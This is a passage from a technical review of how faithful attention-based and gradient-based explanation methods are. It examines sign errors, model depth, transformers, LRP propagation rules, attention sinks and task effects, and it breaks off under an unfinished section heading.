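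Extra layers also caused trouble on Yelp, which has about 100 times as many training examples as SST, so overfitting a small dataset is unlikely to be the only cause.

The paper describes the added layers only as non-linear deep layers and doesn't say where they are in the model, which matters. Layers between the words and the attention layer mix the words further before attention weights them. Layers between the attention layer and the class scores don't change the words' vectors, but they make the scores a non-linear function of the attention layer's output, so attention × gradient is no longer exact. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that depth makes sign errors more common, but a developer can't infer from it which kind of layer to avoid. Averaging over the four models also hides any difference between the LSTM and CNN encoders.

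Extra layers change the model's behaviour as well as the quality of the explanation. A deeper classifier may be more certain of its predictions, so removing one word hardly changes its confidence. If the top-weighted word has practically no effect in 10% of examples for a shallower model and 30% for a deeper one, chance alone can raise the violation rate by as much as 10 percentage points, even though the method is as good as before on every word that has a real effect. To rule this out, a study would have to report the size of ΔC and the random baseline at each depth.

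In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues call the complexity of the architecture and the ability to identify polarity the "two dominant factors" behind violations. In the paper, they say more cautiously that these can be the main factors. They studied only these two, so the experiments don't show that either matters more than, say, the task. They also tested complexity only by adding layers.

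### Do transformers do worse?

The violation rate of attention × gradient is 22 points higher for the transformers than for the simpler models, but this difference mixes the effects of architecture and task, because all the transformer results come from visual question answering.

For raw attention, the task may account for most of the gap. The average rate rose from 0.309 to 0.454, but BUTD, a non-transformer model that answers questions about images, already had a rate of about 0.40.

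The task does not explain the results for integrated gradients as easily. The method had a violation rate of 4% for BUTD on VQA 2.0, but averaged 41.9% over the four combinations of transformer and dataset. Two of those four also used VQA 2.0. For both to match BUTD's 4%, the two that used GQA would have had to average about 80%, far worse than random weights. So integrated gradients almost certainly did much worse on the transformers than on BUTD with the same dataset and the same kind of object regions as inputs. This is the study's best evidence that something about transformers, and not just about images, makes signs harder to get right.

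Attention × gradient was also at a disadvantage on the transformers because Liu and colleagues applied it only to the last attention layer. About a third of the 22-point rise disappears with generic attention attribution, which covers all layers and had a violation rate of 0.212. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of covering all layers, because the two methods also differ in how they treat skip connections and negative values.

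Small effects probably contributed too. Removing randomly chosen inputs lowered the simpler models' confidence by an average of 0.060, measured by comprehensiveness, but lowered the transformers' by only 0.028. When more effects are near zero, chance decides more of the violations. But the transformers depended heavily on some inputs. Removing those that generic attention attribution ranked highest lowered their confidence by 0.318. Removing those ranked highest by attention × gradient in the last layer lowered it by only 0.127, so this method often missed inputs with large effects.

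A fair comparison would use the same dataset, inputs and replacement function for both architectures, and models with similar accuracy and confidence. The explanation would cover every attention layer in both models, and each model would have its own random baseline. Several training runs per model would show how much the rates vary by chance. Liu and colleagues' depth experiment deserves more weight than their comparison of architectures because it kept the task and the basic model fixed, which brings it closer to a fair comparison.

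### How later layers reverse a sign

With one attention layer and a linear readout, attention × gradient exactly predicts the effect of setting an attention weight to zero. Adding more layers can make this prediction wrong because a gradient describes the model only near the actual input.

Suppose the attention layer's output z feeds two units. One passes z on unchanged. The other switches on when z exceeds 1 and subtracts twice the excess. If a single input supplies all of z and z is 1.5, the model's output is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The output falls as z rises there, with a slope of −1, so attention × gradient gives the input a weight of −1.5. But removing the input takes z to 0 and lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, so the input's effect was positive. A linear readout can't produce this error because its slope is the same everywhere. Each non-linear layer can add another point between the actual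 input and the altered one where the slope changes.

Deep models also mix the content of different tokens, so the vector at a word's position describes that word less with each layer. If each of 12 layers kept 80% of a position's content and replaced the rest with content from elsewhere, only about 7% of the original would remain (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

This can change the sign of a word's score. Suppose a model classifies a review as negative, and the projected value for that class is −2 for "good" and 3 for "horrible". Earlier layers have mixed the words, so the vector at the position of "good" is now 20% "good" and 80% "horrible", with a projected value of −0.4 + 2.4 = 2. The last layer gives this position an attention weight of 0.7 and gives "horrible", whose vector is unchanged, the other 0.3. Attention × gradient therefore assigns 1.4 to "good" and 0.9 to "horrible", which makes "good" look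 like the main reason for the negative classification.

The score is 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3. Deleting "good" from the review leaves only "horrible" and raises the score to 3, so the explanation fails the violation test. Zeroing the last layer's attention to the position of "good" instead, without rescaling the other weight, lowers the score to 0.9, so the explanation passes. The explanation therefore gets the sign right for the position but wrong for the word, which is what matters to readers because the heatmap shows them words.

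### Normalisation

Transformers repeatedly normalise their vectors. Usually, a layer subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by the entries' standard deviation. For the vector (4, 1, 1), the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the result is (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). The vector (8, 2, 2) gives the same result, because normalisation removes the vector's length.

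This means input × gradient can give an important token a weight of zero. The weight is the dot product of the token's vector and the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if the vector grew or shrank without changing direction. If the vector goes straight into a normalisation layer, growing or shrinking it has no effect, so the weight is zero. Suppose the class score is the first entry after normalisation, 1.41 in this case. Replacing the token with one whose vector is (1, 4, 1) lowers the score by 2.12, to −0.71, even though input × gradient gives the original token a weight of zero.

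In real networks this product isn't exactly zero, because they add a small constant to the denominator and often put other operations before the first normalisation. But when its true value is close to zero, minor details can determine its sign. This may partly explain why input × gradient had a violation rate of 0.501 on transformers, although Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Normalisation also complicates methods that divide a score among the inputs in shares that are meant to add up. If the layer divides every entry by a standard deviation that depends on all the entries, an entry affects the output both through its own value and by changing the scale of the others. A method that tracks only the first effect treats the scale as fixed. This is reasonable for describing the model's normal run on the input, but removing an input also changes the scale.

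### Rules that forget the class

Relevance propagation can lose information about the later layers when it keeps only positive shares. For example, in a network with two units in each layer, every unit might pass 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. An explanation starts with all the relevance on the first unit for the first class, or on the second unit for the second class.

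| Layers passed | Relevance for the first class | Relevance for the second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.520, 0.480 | 0.480, 0.520 |
| 4 | 0.501, 0.499 | 0.499, 0.501 |

After four layers, the two explanations are nearly identical, so they have the same problem as raw attention and rollout, which give the same map for every class. With signed shares of 1.5 and −0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the difference between them would double at each layer instead of shrinking to a fifth.

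How much this affects a method depends on the method's other steps. Transformer attention attribution multiplies relevance by the gradient of the chosen class in every layer, which restores information about the class. Partial LRP uses only the last layer's heads, so its relevance passes through little of the network, and its violation rate of 0.461 must have other causes.

### Relevance through products

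Attention multiplies queries by keys, and attention weights by values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines how relevance propagation handles these two products and the softmax between them. It uses leave-one-out effects as the standard because they depend only on what the model computes, not on the order of its calculations.

AttnLRP, a 2024 version of relevance propagation, divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. You et al. apply this rule to y = x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, so y = 24. A network can compute y as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃).

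| Input | Relevance with (x₁x₂)x₃ | Relevance with x₁(x₂x₃) | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| x₂ = 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| x₃ = 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 |

In the first network, x₃ gets half of the 24, and x₁ and x₂ split the other half. In the second, x₁ gets half, and x₂ and x₃ split the rest. The two networks give the same output for every input, but x₃ ranks first in the explanation of one and x₁ ranks first in the explanation of the other. In both networks, setting any of the three inputs to zero changes the output from 24 to 0.

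All the signs in this example are correct, so it shows only an error in importance. Extending it to y = x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₄ with x₄ = 8, which gives 24 − 16 = 8, produces a sign error. The second product passes a relevance of −8 to each of its factors, so x₁ gets 6 − 8 = −2 with the first grouping and 12 − 8 = 4 with the second. Setting x₁ to zero lowers y from 8 to 0, so x₁ contributes positively and the first explanation gives it the wrong sign. The violation test would miss this error because x₃ has the largest weight in that explanation, at 12.

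You et al. also tested the problem on trained networks. They built two small attention models for handwritten digits with the same weights but a different order of multiplication. Both models left out the softmax, so the order didn't affect the output, and both were 85% accurate. Yet AttnLRP's explanations of the two models had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and almost no correlation with leave-one-out effects (0.07 and −0.07).

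Integrated gradients gave identical explanations for both models because it depends only on the function a network computes. But its correlation with leave-one-out effects was −0.37, so a method can give equivalent networks the same explanation and still fail to predict what happens when someone removes an input.

In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so a user won't find two groupings of the same model that disagree in this way. The example matters because it shows that the relevance scores depend partly on an arbitrary feature of the calculation.

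### Relevance through softmax

You et al. identify two ways relevance propagation can go wrong at the softmax. If all the scores are equal, the attention weights are positive and equal, and relevance spreads evenly over the inputs even if removing any one of them would change almost nothing. If the scores are large but similar, attention also looks flat, but removing one input may have a large effect that a linear approximation at the current scores misses.

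The formula they give for AttnLRP's softmax step has a further consequence for signs. It sets the relevance of score *zᵢ* to:

zᵢ · (Rᵢ − αᵢ · ΣR)

Here *Rᵢ* is the relevance of attention weight *αᵢ*, and ΣR is the total over all the weights. If two tokens each have a score of 2, their attention weights are both 0.5. If those weights have relevances of 0.3 and 0.1, the scores get relevances of 2 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.2 and 2 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.2. Subtracting 4 from both scores doesn't change the attention weights or the output, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But both scores are now −2, which flips the signs of their relevances to give −0.2 and 0.2.

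CP-LRP, an older rule from *XAI for Transformers*, avoids this step by treating the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes through the values and none through the softmax. AttnLRP's developers had criticised CP-LRP for ignoring how the attention weights arise. To test which rule better predicts the effect of removing a word, You and colleagues applied both to 12-layer BERT models fine-tuned for sentiment on SST and IMDB. They masked one token at a time and measured the change in the predicted class's score before the softmax.

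| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out effects, SST | Correlation, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Skipping the softmax step more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest that the results differ because IMDB's longer reviews contain more correlated words. That fits the problem of redundant evidence, where removing one of several similar words has little effect.

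You et al. then switched from AttnLRP's rule to CP-LRP's in different subsets of layers. On SST, switching layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve, while switching layers 1 to 6 raised it to 0.29. The best single layer to switch was the tenth, which raised the correlation to 0.32. They conclude that softmax propagation does the most damage in the middle and late layers.

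The IMDB results support only part of this conclusion. Switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and switching layers 7 to 12 raised it only to 0.26. The highest value, 0.30, came from switching the first seven, eight or nine layers. So the middle layers seem to matter on both datasets, but switching the last layers helped only on the short texts.

When You and colleagues instead used the more usual measure, removing inputs in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on SST, even though CP-LRP better predicted the effects of single words. The gap between the curves for removing the least and the most relevant words first was 0.83 for AttnLRP and 0.79 for CP-LRP.

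These correlations use signed leave-one-out effects, so they are more informative here than the correlations in many older studies, which used absolute values. But they can't be read as violation rates, because correlation ignores a constant shift. For example, explanation weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 correlate perfectly with effects of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, even though every sign is wrong.

Another reason for caution is that You and colleagues normalised each explanation so that its weights sum to one. If they divided by the plain sum, any explanation whose weights add up to a negative number would have had all its signs reversed. For example, weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 sum to −0.2 and would become −1, 2.5 and −0.5. This could affect the figures for integrated gradients in particular, because its weights add up to the output for the actual input minus the output for the baseline, which can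 be negative.

The study covers BERT and one small attention model, and it acknowledges that masking may itself produce unfamiliar inputs. It proposes treating a whole attention block as one step in relevance propagation, so that neither the grouping of products nor the softmax would need a separate rule, but it doesn't implement this.

### Encoders with similar outputs

Attention weights can lose their meaning even in a model with few layers. The attention layer mixes hidden states, the vectors that the encoder produces at each position. If these vectors are all nearly the same, changing the weights barely changes the mixture. Liu and colleagues cite *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), in which Mohankumar and colleagues traced the failure of attention explanations for LSTM models to this similarity.

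Suppose three positions have projected values of 1.02, 1.00 and 0.98 and attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is 1.012. Swapping the first and third weights lowers it to 0.988. The heatmap looks very different, but the score has changed by only 0.024. This may be why Jain and Wallace could substitute very different attention weights in many texts without noticeably changing the prediction.

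Similar hidden states can also produce violations. Setting the first position's weight to zero and rescaling the others lowers the score from 1.012 to about 0.993. If the first projected value had been 0.98 instead of 1.02, the same removal would have raised the score slightly. Whether the explanation passes therefore depends on a difference of 0.04 in one projected value, which might change from one training run to the next.

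Without rescaling, the score would fall by about 0.7, and a positive weight would easily pass the check. But most of that fall would come from the missing share of attention, not from anything specific to the first position.

Mohankumar and colleagues address this by training the LSTM for lower conicity, a measure of how closely a set of vectors points in the same direction. Penalising hidden states that are too far from the vectors of their own words also reduces mixing. With either change, an attention weight should describe its word better. The weight still has no sign, however, so a more faithful attention heatmap could still mark a suppressing word as supporting.

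It is still unknown whether models whose hidden states are similar to each other have higher violation rates. The 23% rate that Liu and colleagues highlight for integrated gradients came from a CNN model, and their depth experiment averages results from LSTM and CNN encoders. Measuring conicity and the violation rate in the same models, before and after the remedy, would answer the question.

### Attention sinks

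In large language models, the most attended token is often the first one, whatever it happens to be. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks because they absorb attention while carrying little content. *Contribution Weights* measures how much they add to an attention layer's output. It splits a token's contribution into three factors:

contribution = attention weight × relative length × alignment

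The relative length is the length of the token's transformed value vector divided by the length of the layer's output. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions add up to one, and a negative contribution means that the token opposes the output.

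In the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the first token received 63.2% of the attention on average but made up only 24.3% of the contribution. The paper gives the same figures, 70.8% and 14.2%, for both the three-billion and eight-billion-parameter models, so one of those two rows may be a copying error, though the imbalance is large in either case.

For the tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions. Multiplying them by relative length raised this to 58%, while multiplying them by alignment raised it to 83%. Accounting for direction therefore helped much more than accounting for length, which fits the modest results of attention × input norm in the violation test. The average alignment over all sampled pairs of tokens was close to zero (about 0.012), so tokens that oppose the output of their layer must be common.

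The value vectors of sinks point partly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' value vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Even so, the first token's average contribution to the output was positive. *Contribution Weights* argues that sinks cancel the noise that builds up when a head gives a little attention to many tokens. When the researchers shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity rose steadily, so the sink was useful.

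The cancellation also means that a head's output is smallest when some of the attention goes to tokens other than the sink. Suppose the sink's value vector has a length of 0.5, and the mixture of all the other tokens has a length of 1 and a cosine of −0.2 with the sink. The output has a length of 0.5 when the sink gets all the attention, but only about 0.41 when it gets 76%. A heatmap of the attention weights shows the sink's 76% in the strongest colour but doesn't show this cancellation.

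The sink doesn't necessarily lower the model's confidence, because the sign of a contribution weight describes a token's effect on the layer's output, and later layers can reverse that effect before it reaches the predicted class. Suppose that a layer's output is (3, 1) and one token supplies (1, −1) of it. The token's contribution is (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2, so it reinforces the output. If the later layers compute the class score as the first entry plus twice the second, the whole output gives a score of 5, but the token's part of that is −1, so the token counts against the prediction. The paper's tests of importance use the absolute values of the contributions, so they don't check the signs.

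Sinks also make the violation test harder to interpret. When *Contribution Weights* let its removal tests remove sinks, ranking tokens by attention removed them early and the models collapsed immediately. In a classifier, this collapse would often lower the confidence in the original class. A raw attention map with the sink on top would then pass the violation test, even though the sink had provided no evidence for that class. For a related reason, the paper excluded sinks from its main comparison, where contribution weights beat the attention-based scores for every model and removal rate.

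### How strong is the evidence for each factor?

The factors below run from the strongest evidence about violation rates to the weakest.

| Factor | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|
| More non-linear layers | Violation rates rose for almost all methods on two datasets |
| Transformer architecture | Violation rates were higher, but the task and the scope of the explanations differed too |
| Relevance passing through softmax | Lower correlation with signed leave-one-out effects, clearly on SST but hardly on IMDB |
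| Attention sinks | Attention overstates contribution to a layer's output; no measurement of signs for the predicted class |
| Similar hidden states | Attention weights carry less information; no violation rates |
| Token mixing and normalisation | Calculations show how signs can go wrong; no violation rates |

The lower rows aren't necessarily less important in practice. Adding layers can increase mixing, normalisation and the number of bends in the readout at the same time, so the rise in Liu and colleagues' depth experiment may come from any of them. Separating their effects would require comparing models that differ in only one of these, such as two networks of equal depth with and without normalisation.

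## Do the task and the data matter?

Liu and colleagues tested nine datasets but did not isolate any property of the data, so we can't tell from their violation rates whether long texts, many classes or a certain kind of task cause sign errors. Other researchers have varied the task or the data more deliberately, though almost none checked signs. Their results make it likely that the data matter. The clearest way for a sign error to arise is when an input contains evidence both for and against the prediction.

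### The spread across Liu and colleagues' datasets

The study plots its results for every dataset, but its tables give separate rates only for the three in the ablation. Across those three, raw attention's rate varied by 12 points, from 28% on AGNews to 40% on VQA 2.0, while the rate for attention × gradient varied by only 4. Switching from raw attention to attention × gradient lowered the rate by at least 25 points on each dataset, so the method mattered more than the dataset.

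Part of the 12-point range may come from the models, because the image questions in VQA 2.0 need different models from the text datasets. Yelp and AGNews use the same four text models, and their rates differ by only 3 points.

Even among the text datasets, several properties differ at once. 20News has five times as many classes as AGNews but only about a tenth of the training examples. SST and Yelp both have five sentiment classes, but Yelp has far more training examples and usually much longer texts. To isolate one property, someone could train on a small sample of Yelp or merge the 20 topics of 20News into four, leaving everything else unchanged.

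The number of classes probably affects the size of a suppressing effect more than its direction. Suppose a model predicts a class with a confidence of 0.90, and an extra word raises the score of one rival class by 1. With two classes, the rival starts at 0.10 and the confidence falls to 0.77. If 20 rivals share the remaining 0.10 equally, the rival starts at 0.005 and the confidence falls by less than 0.01. The word suppresses the prediction in both cases, but noise could easily hide the second effect.

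### Evidence on both sides

Mixed texts like the Yelp review are the obvious place to look for highly attended words that suppress the prediction. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) observed that models for single texts learn to give high weights to both positive and negative words. One of their film reviews calls the movie great but says it is "too bad" there is no home video. The three highest weights went to "great", "too" and "bad". If the model classified the review as positive, "bad" probably suppressed that prediction. But the researchers didn't remove the word to check, and they don't say which of the three had the largest weight.

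In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Zhang, Wang and colleagues created a sharper conflict by hiding three sentences in a long text, each giving a different value for the same password: "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". When asked for the password, a language model favoured whichever value came first. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the second sentence before the softmax, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, the probability of "Yin" fell, and the answer eventually changed.

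While the model was still answering "Yin", more attention to the second sentence made it less confident, so a positive weight on that sentence would wrongly suggest support. But the softmax gives the first sentence less attention when the second gets more, which may explain part of the drop in confidence. Zhang and colleagues did not report which sentence had the largest explanation weight, so the experiment shows how a sign error could arise but not how often one does.

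The violation rate could change with the share of mixed texts in a dataset, even if the model and the explanation method stay the same. If the most attended word opposed the prediction in half of all mixed reviews and never in one-sided ones, the violation rate would be 10% on a dataset with 20% mixed reviews and 30% on one with 60%. A simple first test would be to compare the violation rate on three-star Yelp reviews, which often combine praise and complaints, with the rate on one-star and five-star reviews.

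### One text or two

Some tasks use one text, such as a review, and others use two, such as a question and a passage. Vashishth and colleagues argue that this difference explains why researchers disagreed about attention in 2019. In their single-text models, the query is a fixed vector learned in training, so each token's score depends only on that token's encoded vector. Attention then works like a gate that lets more of some tokens through than others. In paired tasks, the score also depends on the other text.

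Researchers compared recurrent models with learned attention to versions with altered attention weights. In one version, every token had the same weight during both training and testing. In another, they shuffled the learned weights among the tokens at test time.

| Task | Score lost with equal weights | Score lost with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Single texts (sentiment, news topics) | −0.2 to 1.0 points | 0.7 to 10.7 points |
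| Paired texts (inference, question answering) | 26.6 to 49.8 points | 27.6 to 68.8 points |
| Translation | 8.7 to 10.6 points | 12.1 to 30.1 points |

The first two rows show accuracy, and the translation row shows BLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects a model's reasoning in text-pair tasks and translation but not in single-text tasks.

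A simpler explanation for much of this gap is the design of the paired models. As the paper describes them, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the tokens in one text. The other text can affect the answer only through the attention weights, so making the weights equal removes its effect. On SNLI, this lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%, which is about chance for three classes. The experiment therefore shows that these models need attention to use the other text, but not that the tokens with the highest weights support the answer.

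Even for single texts, calling attention a gate doesn't explain whether an input raises or lowers the model's output, because a gate only controls how much of the input gets through. The distinction between single-text tasks and other tasks also fits older models better than transformers. In BERT, shuffling the attention weights lowered accuracy on single texts too.

Their manual check shows that a sensible heatmap can mean little in a single-text task. Annotators looked at the three most attended words in 100 examples with the original attention weights and 100 with shuffled weights. With shuffled weights, the words were relevant in only 12% of the film reviews, but the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly. On bAbI, the model answered only 24% of the questions correctly after shuffling.

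All these experiments measure how much attention matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the prediction. When the researchers removed the most attended token, they used a distance measure that records only the size of the change. We still don't know how paired texts affect signs. Liu and colleagues' experiments could help answer this because they used the same four text models on four single-text datasets and three paired ones, but their published averages combine the two groups.

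### Shortcuts through the attention weights

Attention weights can also themselves carry information about the class. Suppose a model attends to the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. Later layers could then identify the class from the position of the attended word, whatever the word means. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) calls this a combinatorial shortcut.

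To demonstrate this, they trained classifiers on film reviews but restricted attention to the first five words and four extra tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". The extra tokens were the same in every review, so they contained no information about it. But the query encoded the whole review, so the attention layer could still pass on the sentiment.

In the simpler model, which adds up the attended vectors, the extra tokens received 68.3% of the attention in positive reviews and 93.5% in negative ones. Nearly all of this attention went to "A" in positive reviews and to the other three tokens in negative ones. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because the fixed word vector for "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for the other three are slightly closer to "bad". In a model with a more complex encoder after the attention layer, the extra tokens received 17.0% of the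 attention in positive reviews and 85.2% in negative ones.

This setting strongly encourages a shortcut, because the first five words of a film review rarely reveal the verdict. An ordinary classifier can attend to the whole text, so a shortcut helps it less. The figures also come from the training data, where a model can fit patterns that don't hold for new texts.

A shortcut does not necessarily reverse signs. If the model uses attention to "A" as a signal for "positive", removing "A" would probably lower its confidence in "positive", and raw attention would pass the violation test. The heatmap would correctly mark a token that the model uses, but it would not show which words made the review positive.

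A second experiment, by Bai and colleagues, comes closer to a sign error. They used L2X, which trains a separate network to select a few words as the explanation for another model's prediction, and checked how often the original model made the same prediction from those words alone. With ten words per film review, the predictions matched in 89.2% of cases. When the selecting network also received the prediction it had to explain, the figure fell to 48.8%, because shortcuts led the network to select meaningless words.

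There were only two classes, so in the other 51.2% of cases the model predicted the opposite class when given only the selected words. That is a serious failure for an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the words opposed the original prediction in the full review. Ten isolated words are an unusual input, and the model may have defaulted to one class on such inputs.

Bai and colleagues tested two remedies. One first trains the later layers with random attention, and the other reweights the training examples so that the attention pattern reveals less about the class. On film reviews, random attention raised agreement with the original prediction from 48.8% to 97.1%, and reweighting raised it to 94.3%. On images of the digits 3 and 8, random attention lowered agreement from 94.9% to 66.3%, while reweighting raised it to 99.8%. They suggest that random attention works better on the reviews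 because a few random words often reveal the sentiment of a text, while a few random pixels rarely reveal a digit.

### When the task and the model interact

Whether an explanation ranks inputs well can depend on the combination of task and model, as Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They tested attention, gradients, input × gradient and integrated gradients on eight datasets with an LSTM model and RoBERTa. They used attention as an explanation only for the LSTM, because there is no single way to turn RoBERTa's many heads into one weight per token.

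Their procedure adapts remove and retrain to data with redundant evidence. It masks the 10% of tokens with the largest explanation weights, retrains the model and computes new explanations before masking the next 10%. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", which still reveals the sentiment. Once the retrained model relies on "liked", a faithful explanation should highlight that word, and the next round should mask it. An explanation counts as faithful if the model's performance falls further than with random masking.

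No method was consistently best. The datasets ranged from sentence pairs with an average of 16 tokens to clinical notes with more than 2,200. On notes about diabetes, gradients were better than random masking only when the researchers recomputed the explanations after each round. Madsen and colleagues report that these clinical notes contain many redundancies, so redundant evidence would often be a problem for the violation test there.

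The study shows differences in ranking, not reversed signs. It measures task performance, and two of its four methods, attention and the gradient, can't return negative weights. The gradient can't because the researchers use only its length.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses the same recursive masking without retraining, on models fine-tuned to handle masked text. It also introduces signed and absolute versions of existing explanation methods, and comparing them could show whether the signs carry useful information. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, the absolute version masks the −0.4 token second, and the signed version masks it last. If that token does suppress the correct class, the signed order should reduce performance sooner.

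### Long inputs

Zhang and colleagues report that in prompts of 10,000 tokens, existing explanation methods put more than 90% of their total weight on irrelevant text. They hid a sentence with a password in a long distracting text and asked the model for the password. Their hit ratio is the share of weight placed correctly, meaning on the system prompt, the sentence with the password or the final question.

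The results for Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, were typical. AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, was the best existing method at each of these lengths. Zhang and colleagues' own method, attention bias optimisation, searches for the smallest changes to the attention scores that make the answer more likely.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
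|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Input × gradient | 13.6% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Attention bias optimisation | 45.3% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

At 10,000 tokens, even the new method put about 85% of its weight on irrelevant tokens. But the hit ratio exaggerates the decline, because longer prompts contained more irrelevant tokens while the number of relevant ones stayed at about 72. With AT2, the average relevant token had about three times the weight of an irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and about eight times at 10,000. A reader who looks only at the strongest colours may therefore be no worse off with the longer prompt, even though the total weight on irrelevant text is much larger.

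The measure also assumes that the distracting text has no effect on the answer. This is reasonable given what the text means, but the researchers did not check it by removing pieces of the text. The hit ratio doesn't compare the sign of any weight with the direction of an effect, so they showed only that explanations spread their weight too widely. Their own method doesn't solve the sign problem, because it uses the size of each change to the attention scores as the explanation weight.

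Basu and Chakraborty's win rates also varied with text length, task and language, but they don't measure signs either.

### Preferred words and positions

An explanation method may favour certain words or positions regardless of what the model has learned. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this with six methods, none based on attention. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on artificial sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no word or position could help predict the label of a new sequence. An unbiased method's largest weight should be equally likely to fall on any position.

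The researchers measured how far the actual distribution was from an even one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, whereas integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. The plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence for ModernBERT.

The bias also depended on the model and the data. On sequences of 20 different punctuation marks, BERT had an average position bias of 0.30, compared with 0.06 for ModernBERT. But ModernBERT had a larger bias towards particular tokens, 0.29 compared with 0.19 for BERT.

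A biased explanation of a model that learned nothing useful may still be correct. The model's output could depend on the first token even if that doesn't help it predict random labels. Kamp and colleagues found comprehensiveness close to zero, but this can't rule out such a dependence, because they measured the change in the probability of the correct label. If a token always raised the probability of the first class by 0.20, the change would be +0.20 for examples with that label and −0.20 for the others, which would average to zero with random labels.

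They also had the models classify real sentences by whether they describe cause and effect. Each input combined three sentences of the same kind, and the dataset included all six possible orders. Although the models classified almost every input correctly, BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements.

The study examined where the largest weight falls, not whether its sign is right. But if the largest weight tends to fall at certain positions, the violation test could be applied to a token with almost no effect.

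### Attention that runs opposite to importance

Attention rankings can have worse problems than disagreeing with other measures of importance. In *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, Ali (2026) trained a graph attention network to distinguish people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from controls by the activity of genes in their blood. The model represents genes as points in a network and learns how much weight to give each connection. The data came from 76 people, 39 of them with the disorder.

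Ali compared each gene's average attention with its permutation importance, which is how much shuffling that gene's values among the participants reduces performance. Over 475 genes, the rank correlation was −0.35, so genes with more attention tended to matter less. Attention's correlation with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, was −0.22.

For the top 100 genes of each method, the correlation between attention and permutation importance was −0.57. If this group includes every gene in either top 100, much of that correlation could come from how the genes were selected. A gene that ranks low on one measure can enter the group only by ranking high on the other. Two unrelated rankings of 475 genes would have a correlation of about −0.58 in such a group. This selection effect doesn't apply to the weaker correlation of −0.35.

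A negative correlation between rankings means that attention ranked unimportant genes highly. This is also not a polarity violation, because it doesn't show that those genes counted against the prediction. Permutation importance doesn't measure that direction either, because it is based on how well the model separates patients from controls, and a gene can change individual predictions without improving the separation.

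Ali suggests that attention may have followed a dominant technical or structural pattern, such as the total amount of RNA in a sample or the number of connections a gene has. Several of the genes that received the most attention were correlated with markers of many unrelated blood cell types, which fits a technical cause. The number of connections is also a plausible explanation because the attention weights on the connections leading into a gene normally sum to one. Their average is therefore 1/4 for a gene with four connections and 1/40 for a gene with 40, whatever the model has learned.

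The model may not have learned anything about the disorder. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient above a random control, was 0.644. Models trained on shuffled diagnoses averaged 0.613, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.327). The negative correlations may therefore be weak evidence about attention in a model that works well.

The gene *RSAD2* came closer to a sign error. It appeared among the most attended connections in two of the five cross-validation rounds, but performance improved when Ali set its values to zero and retrained the model. This improvement could easily be chance, given so few participants and a newly trained model. It also concerns performance across the group rather than the model's confidence in any one person's diagnosis.

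## Which method suits which model and purpose?

For most attention models, the best method to try first is one that multiplies attention weights by gradients. The main exception is decoder language models, which generate text one token at a time, because the evidence on gradients is much less encouraging for them. The choice also depends on whether the user needs the direction of each input's effect or only a ranking, and on how many times the user can run the model.

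### Direction or only a ranking

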